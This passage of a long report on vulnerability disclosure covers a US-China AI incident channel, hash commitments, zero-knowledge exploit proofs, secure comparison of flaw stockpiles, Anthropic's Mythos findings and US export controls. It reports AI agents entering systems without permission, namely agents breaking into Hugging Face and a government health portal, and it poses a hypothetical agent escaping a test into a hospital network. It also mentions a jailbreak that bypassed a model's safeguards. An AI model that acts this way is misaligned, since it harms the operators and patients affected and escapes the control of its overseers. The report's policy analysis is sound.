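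China and the United States differ more about the purpose of the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called it an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone and wanted the UN to have the central role in governing the technology. Trump stressed the dialogue's limits, saying in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead.

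Bessent described a more practical purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

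The two governments had not publicly defined an incident either. Analysts suggested possibilities in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, entering computers in the other country without permission. In recent cases, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

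*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar unresolved questions before the November talks. It said the two sides still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI security risks, and Trump said afterwards that the two countries would work together on safety rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement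 from the talks included this. None of the three articles reports that the incident channel has opened.

The dialogue has had at least one round, if the September talks count. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counts them as the first and says the two sides had confirmed the next for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that next round as due in November.

The announced channel covers incidents, so it doesn't oblige either side to disclose a flaw, which may make it easier to run. When a government reports that its own country's AI has gone wrong, it has no spy to protect, because the information comes from the company that ran the system. But that company may want to hide how capable its model is or how its safeguards failed. In Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, Chan said that Chinese laboratories were afraid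 of revealing anything that might hurt their reputation, although tests have found worrying behaviour in Chinese models too.

Each government would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo said. He also thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. If American companies expected Chinese intelligence to read the technical details of every report, they would have good reason to tell their own government as little as possible.

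The recipient would mainly want to know whether the incident was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The agent's full record of instructions and actions would be the most convincing evidence, but it could also show the recipient how to repeat the attack.

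A first notice wouldn't need to include that record. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital network in Shanghai. The notice could give the addresses the agent used, the times it was active and the machines it reached, which the hospital could check against its own logs. The company would also have to say that it had stopped the agent, which the hospital could check by watching whether the traffic ended.

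## Proving or comparing findings without handing them over

Cryptographers have developed tools that make it easier to persuade a recipient while keeping a finding secret. With a hash commitment, a discloser can later prove that it had a finding by a certain date. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can show that a program is exploitable without revealing the exploit. Governments can also compare their stockpiles of flaws and learn only which ones they have in common.

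### Committing to a finding in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an unknown file or produce two files with the same hash.

To commit to a finding *m*, the discloser picks a long random number *r* and publishes

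*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

where *H* is the hash function. Once the maker has released a fix, the discloser publishes *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. If they match, the discloser had *m* when it published *c*.

The random number matters because a short finding can be easy to guess. Suppose the discloser commits only to the name of a function and a type of flaw, and an attacker knows which program it has been studying. If the program has 20,000 functions and there are 500 types of flaw, the attacker has 10 million possibilities to try. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the match. A similar attack works on short passwords, according to the entry on weak hashes in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, reproduced by GCVE. If *r* is a random 256-bit number, the attacker would have to try 2²⁵⁶ values of it for each of the 10 million possibilities,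 which is infeasible.

By 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, more than 99 per cent of which had no fix yet. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published only hashes of documents about some of these findings that day, as commitments, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The findings included a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

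They used a standard hash function, SHA-3-224, and did not mention adding a random number to each document before hashing it. This was probably safe, because an attacker would have had to guess the exact text of a document describing a vulnerability or an exploit. The post gave away more than the hashes did. It said that one flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, that the monitor was written in a memory-safe language, and that a customer's system could write into the host's memory. Few widely used products fit that description. Anthropic's later list of disclosed flaws includes a similar one, possibly the same one, in Amazon's monitor, Firecracker.

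A commitment also gives readers little reason to believe a warning before the discloser reveals the document. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". A discloser with a reputation to lose probably wouldn't hash an empty file, but a recipient that distrusts the discloser can't check the contents until the document is revealed.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes in a public ledger of findings that it had reported or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a structured document with fields for the project, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it and a hash of the test exploit. The listed fields do not include a random number, *r*, to prevent guessing. A detailed description makes guessing impractical, but adding *r* would take almost no effort and would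 also protect a finding with a short or predictable entry.

A discloser could also cheat by committing to hundreds of guesses and revealing only those that turned out to be right. Anthropic guards against this well by keeping every hash on the ledger and marking the ones it withdraws, so readers can see how many it never revealed.

The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic says they come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. The blog Kalzumeus advises comparing a file with a hash posted where nobody can edit it. Copies saved by outsiders serve this purpose. For example, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list on 23 May, gave the new site's count as 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 projects. Anyone who saved the hashes that day could prove they existed by then.

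### Turning a program's run into a statement

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) announced that the security company Trail of Bits and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University would spend four years developing software to produce such proofs for exploits. DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for the work.

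Suppose a program sets aside 8 bytes for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. Both sides have the program, and the exploit is a 12-byte name that only the prover has.

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, built a tool that translates the program into a small set of simple instructions. The prover runs them on the secret name and records every step, including which instruction ran, the values the processor was holding, and what it read from or wrote to memory. The tool also produces a circuit, a huge set of simple calculations that checks this record. The circuit confirms that each step follows from the last and that every read returns whatever the program last wrote in that place. It sets one flag if any step is invalid and another if the program breaks a safety rule, here by writing a ninth byte. The prover has to convince the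 verifier of this statement:

> I know an input *x* such that program *P*, run on *x* for *T* steps, ends with the first flag off and the second flag on.

Broadly, the prover commits to every value in the record, and the verifier makes random checks that a false record would almost certainly fail. Random numbers mask the answers, so the verifier learns that the checks succeeded but not what the record contains.

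Checking every memory access for errors would make the circuit enormous. But the prover already knows where the error will happen, so it commits to that secret address at the start, and the circuit checks only whether the program uses that address correctly.

### What the proofs cost

Cuéllar and colleagues tested three flaws that were already public. One was in GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance games console, and another was in FFmpeg, which plays and converts video. Both flaws could make the program write outside the memory set aside for an image. The third was Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that Bloomberg accused the NSA of keeping secret.

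| Program | Instructions in the program | Steps in the run | Multiplications in the circuit | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

An ordinary processor can execute 1.3 million simple instructions in about a millisecond. Proving the OpenSSL run took a day and a half on a machine with 128 processor cores. That may be acceptable for one serious flaw but would be hard to repeat for thousands. The researchers also had to divide FFmpeg into parts by hand to make its circuit smaller.

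For Heartbleed, they had to prove that a server sends one user's secrets to another. They had the program label a password with the connection it arrived on, and the circuit checked whether bytes with that label left on a different connection. The circuit was 30.6 per cent smaller than one that compares two complete runs.

Both sides have to agree on the labels, so the verifier learns that the flaw leaks passwords over the network. It also learns the program's version, an upper limit on the number of steps and something about the kinds of instruction involved. It does not learn that the fault is in the "heartbeat" messages that computers use to check whether a connection is still open. An attacker who saw the statement would know what to look for but would still have to search 340,000 instructions.

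The protocol is interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who takes part. A third party who later saw the messages could not rule out that the two sides had made them up. This helps a discloser who worries that a recipient will pass the evidence on. A public warning needs a non-interactive proof, which is a file that anyone can check.

Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, produced non-interactive proofs about compiled programs without needing their source code, so an outsider could use the method on commercial software. They tested it on programs for the MSP430, a small chip used in embedded devices. Cuéllar and colleagues, who call the system Reverie, report that it could prove exploits from hacking competitions that ran for up to 51,000 processor cycles.

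### Newer tools and a forged proof

More recent work uses zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which can run any program written in their instruction set and produce a proof of the run. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a use on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs financial programs. A finder could prove that a secret series of transactions drains a program's funds, revealing only a summary of the blockchain's state before and after. A finder hoping for a reward has good reason to hide the transactions, because anyone who saw them could take the money first.

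*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a zkVM proof applies to the compiled program that ran, which may not match the source code. The analysts who examined Huawei's equipment for Britain similarly could not reliably match its source code to the program in use. A maker who receives a proof has to check that it applies to the version customers run.

The most prominent recent use of a zero-knowledge proof in disclosure came in March 2026, when Google's quantum computing group published lower estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The group kept the designs, called circuits, secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says that unsupported estimates could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so the group published a zero-knowledge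 proof to support its estimates. Symbolic Software (2026) praised the idea but noted that the proof covered only a circuit for adding two points on the curve, which is one part of the attack.

A month later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a better circuit. The circuit supposedly needed 1,164 quantum bits and no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations. Google's smallest design needed 1,175 quantum bits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the forgery. Trail of Bits said that nobody could tell it from a proof of a real improvement by examining the cryptography.

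After the forgery, the proof alone could no longer establish that Google's circuits were real, although the forgery didn't show that they were fake. Other proving software has had comparable faults. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs already in use, all of a kind that can let a false claim pass as proven. The makers confirmed and fixed all 14. A government that receives such a proof from a rival would therefore want its own specialists to examine the software, which they could do without seeing the exploit.

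Even a sound proof shows only that a vulnerability exists. It can't show that anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, which was the evidence radio users in Vietnam demanded, and it gives the maker little help in fixing the flaw. If the discloser trusts the maker, an ordinary report is quicker and more useful. A zero-knowledge proof is better for convincing people who should not have the exploit, such as customers deciding whether to disconnect a product or a rival government that wants a reason to take a warning seriously.

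### Comparing two stockpiles

If two governments know of the same flaw, each has less reason to keep it secret. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for finding such matches without revealing the other flaws each government knows of.

ExTRUST describes each flaw by its type, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. The types and products come from standard public lists. The system leaves out free text because two people would describe the same flaw differently. The researchers estimated about 2⁹ types, 2¹⁹ products and 2⁵³ possible function names, which gives about 2⁸¹ combinations.

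In their first prototype, every state put hashes of its flaws in a shared database. This had the guessing problem described above, since any state could test possible descriptions against its own copy without the others noticing. The figure of 2⁸¹ overstates the protection because it assumes that an attacker has to try every combination of up to three English words as a function name. For open-source software, the attacker can read the names in the code.

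The second version uses multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. They express the calculation as a circuit of simple logical operations and run it on scrambled data. For each flaw it holds, a state enters a hash of the flaw's description and two random keys. The circuit releases one key if another state has the same flaw and the other if not.

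Suppose state A holds flaws in a mail server and a router, and state B holds the same router flaw and one in a phone. In this simplified example, short numbers stand for the hashes and keys:

| State | Flaw | Hash | Key if nobody else has it | Key if another state has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mail server | 17 | 301 | 822 |
| A | Router | 42 | 459 | 176 |
| B | Router | 42 | 938 | 264 |
| B | Phone | 63 | 715 | 590 |

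The circuit merges the hashes into one sorted list, 17, 42, 42, 63, and compares neighbours. Only the two 42s match, so it selects the keys 301, 176, 264 and 715 and shuffles them, so that both states see, for example, 264, 301, 715, 176. State A recognises 176 and knows that B has the router flaw, and B learns the same about A from 264. State A never saw B's list of keys, so it can't learn anything about the phone from 715. Each state also pads its list with random entries up to an agreed length, so the other can't count its flaws.

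With more than two states, the keys don't show which of the others has a matching flaw. The states can then discuss disclosing it, but the system doesn't require them to.

Reinhold and colleagues estimated the running time in minutes:

| Most flaws held by any state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

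The running times for ExTRUST are estimates from a random circuit of about the right size, run on five servers with a simulated long-distance connection. ExTRUST itself could take more or less time, but even several hours would hardly matter for a comparison that governments run once a week.

The system also protects honest states from some kinds of cheating. An honest state can rely on the result even if all the others cheat, and no state can copy another's entries or withdraw its own. The researchers had hoped that any state could check for matches whenever it liked, but every comparison now needs the other states to take part. They considered this a small drawback in return for preventing secret guessing.

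### Different descriptions and missing flaws

The cryptography compares descriptions exactly, so two states can hold the same flaw and fail to find a match. One expert may call it a faulty length calculation while another names the buffer overflow it causes, and they may place it in different functions. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. The entry's title places the flaw at line 827 of "sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc", a file that belongs to a tool for detecting memory errors. A specialist who traced the fault back would probably name a function in FreeRDP instead.

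Official catalogue numbers are not a reliable way to tell whether two parties have found the same flaw. Anthropic's list gives two numbers, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-6678, for a single finding in the wolfSSL encryption library, and a secret flaw has no public number. Anthropic also discovered that many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Its hashes could not have revealed the duplicates, because each hash covers a finding's own identifier and description.

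More detailed descriptions in ExTRUST would make false matches between different flaws less likely, but states would be more likely to miss real matches. Reinhold and colleagues preferred to miss matches, since a state might give up a valuable flaw after a false one. They left it to later research to test whether experts working separately would describe the same flaw identically, and until someone does, nobody can say how many shared flaws the system would find.

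States can also leave flaws out, and no circuit can detect the omissions. An agency would be tempted to enter only flaws it was willing to lose and hold back its best ones. It would then never learn whether a rival also had those, which gives it some incentive to be honest. Still, finding no matches would be poor evidence that two stockpiles were different.

### Guessing what the other side holds

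A state can also enter guesses at flaws it hasn't found. A match would reveal the product, the function and the type of flaw, which might be enough for a skilled team to find it. Reinhold and colleagues discussed this attack on their first prototype. Multi-party computation doesn't prevent it, because the circuit processes a guess the same way as a real finding.

It does make guessing slower. A state that tries 1,000 guesses a week would need about 190 years to test all 10 million possibilities for the program in the earlier example. But if it tries only the 2,000 functions that handle data from outside and the ten most common types of flaw, it can test all 20,000 combinations in 20 weeks. The other states might notice its list growing, because states can't withdraw old entries and everyone learns the length of the longest list before each comparison. An agreed limit on list length would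 be a simple defence.

The holder of the flaw would also see the match, and might wrongly conclude that a rival already had it. The researchers recognised that a state could exploit this by submitting a likely guess to scare the holder into disclosing the flaw. Users of the software would benefit, but agencies would soon stop trusting the system.

They also described a version that reports a match only when at least three states hold a flaw. A state guessing alone would then learn nothing about a flaw that only one other state held, though two states working together still could. A stronger defence would require each entry to include a zero-knowledge proof that the flaw exists. But if each proof took as long as the one for OpenSSL, 1,000 entries would take a single machine more than four years.

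Cheap AI discovery probably makes guessing easier, though none of these researchers has tested this. A model can suggest which functions look suspicious, so a state no longer has to try them all. Carlini and colleagues reported that about a thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Anthropic's count of candidate flaws, taken before human review, reached 37,966 by November. A government with a similar list could submit the unchecked candidates and use the matches to choose which ones to investigate.

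But a state whose model can find a flaw directly has less need to trick a rival into revealing it. If rediscovery becomes as common as the cases from 2026 suggest, honest states would also find more matches, and ExTRUST would be more useful. AI might also help with the descriptions, if states used similar models to write them. Guessing seems most dangerous while models can quickly produce plausible candidates but confirming them still takes skilled people.

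### What a hidden finding still gives away

Google kept its quantum circuits secret but published how many quantum bits and operations they needed. Within about two months, other researchers had reproduced and improved the circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Those researchers may already have been close, but Google had told them that a better design existed and roughly how good it was, which gave them a reason to keep looking and a target. Concern that revealing a result's existence helps others find it may also explain why Coppersmith refused to say whether IBM had known a stronger attack on DES.

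Comparing stockpiles can reveal more than the states intend. In the example above, A now knows that B can break into the router. If A's own ministries use that router, A can look for past intrusions by B, as it could after a public disclosure. B also learns that its phone flaw had no match on A's list. Unless A withheld it, A doesn't know about the flaw, so B has reason to think that its exploit will still work on A's officials' phones.

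## Software flaws found by AI

The American equities process disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after announcing the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, the often unpaid people who look after programs whose code anyone can read. Anthropic could say openly how it had found them, because revealing that a model found a flaw does not send an informant to prison or lead an enemy to change its ciphers.

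### What a discloser still has to protect

The list of unpatched flaws is the most dangerous thing to lose, because anyone who steals it can start attacking without their own AI model.

The way the discloser used the model is a method, though probably a short-lived one. Much of the method is in the software around the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a tool that helps the model map a program, sends copies of the model to search the parts, sorts the results and writes reports. Anthropic gives the tool to qualifying customers' security teams on request, and Cisco has published the specification for a similar system. An intelligence agency would be more secretive about such a tool, because the tool's settings could show which products the agency was searching.

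Companies and governments differ most over how much to reveal about a model's capability, because AI companies need to impress customers. Anthropic announced that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in a previous version. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move".

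A government using the same model has more to hide. *Anthropic's Mythos AI found flaws in classified US systems within hours* (Euronews, 24 June 2026) attributes the claim in its title to officials. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA had used Mythos to search government code and networks, even though Anthropic was on a federal blacklist. The speed is hard to judge without knowing what access the model had. It is less surprising if the model had the source code and a login than if it started from outside. Either way, the news could prompt a hostile intelligence service to use its own models against any American systems it can reach.

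Models can also help hide older kinds of sources. An agency that learns of a flaw from an intercepted message can run a commercial model on the program's code. If the model finds the flaw without a hint, the agency can truthfully tell the maker that a model found it, and the maker has little reason to question one more report of this kind. But the agency can't use this explanation if it also wants to warn that a rival is attacking people, since a model that reads code doesn't observe attacks.

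### Mythos Preview and its first partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. Techzine (2026) counts more than 40 organisations at the start, all limited to defensive work. By 22 May there were about 50.

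The partners' agreements included confidentiality terms, which seem to have stopped them from publishing their findings. In May Anthropic loosened the terms. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, partners could share their findings with one another, affected companies, government authorities and the press. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the start.

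This is plausible, because a software company has reasons not to publicize hundreds of unpatched flaws. The secrecy protected the companies whose products had the flaws, whereas secrecy in an intelligence report mainly protects the source. The new terms allowed partners to share their findings but did not require it, so a regulator that wanted to know about a particular product still depended on someone choosing to tell it.

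### Europe asks to see the findings

The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the early users of Mythos were about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and that British financial institutions joined later. European banks and ministries rely on much of the same software. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU members demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in that software, because no European institution could see the findings. The central bank called the euro area's banks together to discuss the danger.

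Europeans also had to rely on Anthropic's claims about what the model could do. *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026), by the Dutch research institute TNO, noted that nobody outside the programme could verify the claims and that some experts considered them marketing. It still treated the danger as serious because other companies were developing similar models.

Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times without much progress, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access, but an ENISA spokesperson said the two sides were still working out the conditions. The Next Web thought the difficulties probably included what ENISA could pass to member states and which systems it could test.

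Access to the model would only partly address the complaint. ENISA could search European software, but it would repeat work Glasswing partners had already done and wouldn't receive their findings. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover flaws that nobody is exploiting yet. Only the partner and the software's maker know about a flaw that Mythos alone has found, until someone chooses to tell European authorities.

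The programme later became less American. Cloud Security Alliance reports that it grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). The company said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

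The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses its legal basis. Commerce used a power to require licences when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to all foreigners worldwide. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

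The suspension of Fable 5 and the export controls were therefore the same event. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards and gave access to the model's full hacking ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The letter gave Anthropic no details. The officials may have withheld the details to protect their source, or may not have had them. Without details, a maker can do little about a flaw except withdraw the product, as Anthropic did.

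On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. By mid-July the administration had relaxed the order, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

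The order made no distinction between allies and rivals. It treated a defender at a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer alike as foreigners, and the June exemption favoured organisations in the United States. One expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. In the same month, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, the heads of the security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly urged defenders to use AI to move faster, as their adversaries were doing. The US government had just locked defenders in the other four countries out of two of the strongest models, at least for a time.

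Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so ENISA could presumably still have used Mythos Preview if the two sides had agreed on terms. But any foreign agency could now see that a single unpublished letter might suddenly end its access.

### From candidate to patch

News reports often give a single number of flaws found by Mythos, usually "more than 10,000". That figure, from May, covers the serious flaws that Glasswing partners found, mostly in their own software, and there is no public breakdown by stage of repair. Anthropic gives much more detail about its separate search of open-source projects. Anthropic's dashboard showed these counts on 2 November 2026, for Mythos Preview and its other models together:

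| Stage | What it counts | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Everything the models flagged, before any human check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that maintainers have answered | 3,635 |
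| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 629 |

"Confirmed" includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. "Patched" means that a fix exists, even if few users have installed it.

The largest drop comes before anyone outside Anthropic and its reviewers has to act. Outside firms had checked only about one candidate in six. The next large drop comes at patching. Maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 per cent (97 of 1,596) in May.

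Maintainers had received the reports of those first 1,596 flaws at least 164 days earlier, well over the usual 90 days. Even if all 629 patches in November were for flaws in that group, 967 would have had no known fix. Some of the 1,596 were false alarms, since Anthropic had sent many unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. If one in ten was false, roughly the share that reviewers rejected among the more serious findings, about 800 flaws would remain. Maintainers had declined to fix some of these and had probably fixed others quietly, so the true backlog is smaller, though still large.

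A shortage of labour seems to hold up repairs more than secrecy does. The maintainers had been told about these flaws and had answered most of the reports, but they lacked the time to fix them all. Several told Anthropic that they were short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that search their own code do better. Anthropic reported that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its products, and explained that they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic was advertising the product, and those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison supports the view that labour is the main constraint.

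Secrecy does carry a risk earlier, while a finding waits for review or for somebody to write the report. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route by November, although Anthropic may have reported some of them directly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in the public ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Somebody else had found those flaws or removed them by accident, and an attacker who found one in the meantime would not have reported it.

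Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found reasons to treat the counts cautiously. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Schneier had complained in June that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details. The later dashboard gives more details, including clear definitions, but outsiders still can't examine most of the findings.

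### What attackers exploited

The dashboard doesn't show whether anyone is using the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks across the industry from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures in the public catalogue rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers were seen using only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months.

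Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, and flaws that were already public account for the rest of the increase, about four a month. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits.

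Earlier disclosure might have prevented some of the zero-day attacks, whereas public flaws usually require owners to install fixes faster. By these rough figures, zero-days still made up about 60 per cent of exploited flaws in 2026, so disclosure matters a good deal even though most of the growth was in public flaws. Google's data can't show how many of the zero-days a government or company already knew about and was keeping secret.

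The flaws that AI finds seem to be more dangerous than others. Half of the flaws that Google considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Google attributed much of the difference to researchers using their models to search sensitive software. The comparison leaves out many cases because the vulnerability catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix such flaws without listing them.

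An AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust software, which companies use to control computers remotely. A group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups followed within a week. Companies that install updates once a month would usually not have fixed the flaw by then.

### How Gold Eagle handles reports

With so many flaws and so few attacks, defenders need to know which flaws to fix first. The US clearinghouse Gold Eagle is supposed to help them decide, and companies can send it flaws found with AI. Mondaq explains that finders of ordinary flaws still report directly to VINCE, the government's existing disclosure platform, and that victims of an attack use other channels.

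Participants can coordinate before they search, so that two of them don't spend money scanning the same program. VINCE belongs to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. An editor there told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to rank the reports before the institute's analysts decide whether to start coordinated disclosure with the software's maker.

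The public descriptions don't explain how Gold Eagle's software recognises a duplicate. A clearinghouse can do this more easily than governments comparing secret stockpiles, because it holds the full reports. If two reports describe a crash in different words, an engineer can repair the fault described in one and then run the exploit from the other. If that exploit no longer works, the two crashes probably have the same cause.

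Once Gold Eagle has confirmed a flaw, it is meant to inform the software's maker, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure companies. The White House announcement mentions American infrastructure companies and defenders in the federal government and private sector, but no foreign partners. A foreign maker would presumably hear about a flaw in its own product, and foreign users would get the fix along with everyone else. But while the fix is being prepared, an allied ministry might not receive the advice that American agencies get.

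At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) noted in late July that the government had not explained how companies could join, how it would keep their reports confidential or how it would set priorities. Companies also rely on a 2015 law that protects them from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had told reporters that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

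Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse would be valuable, but she doubted that the analysts at Carnegie Mellon had enough money for a programme of this size, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target", a concern European specialists had raised about the EU's reporting platform. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for a new body and wanted the government to restore staff and partnerships at CISA instead. Other experts thought the Treasury lacked the expertise and the trust of researchers.

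The institute responded to the staffing concern by citing automation, and CISA pointed out that it was helping to run the programme. Neither response addresses the risk of theft. A clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting its copy of a test exploit once the maker had confirmed the flaw, but it would then need the maker's help to recognise any later duplicate.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued for leaving disclosure to companies, with Glasswing as a model, because a government clearinghouse would be too slow. Glasswing did give a powerful tool directly to people who could repair their own code. But one company chose the members. The Project published its argument on 18 June, six days after a single government letter had led that company to switch off two of its models.

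### Telling Australia about an intrusion

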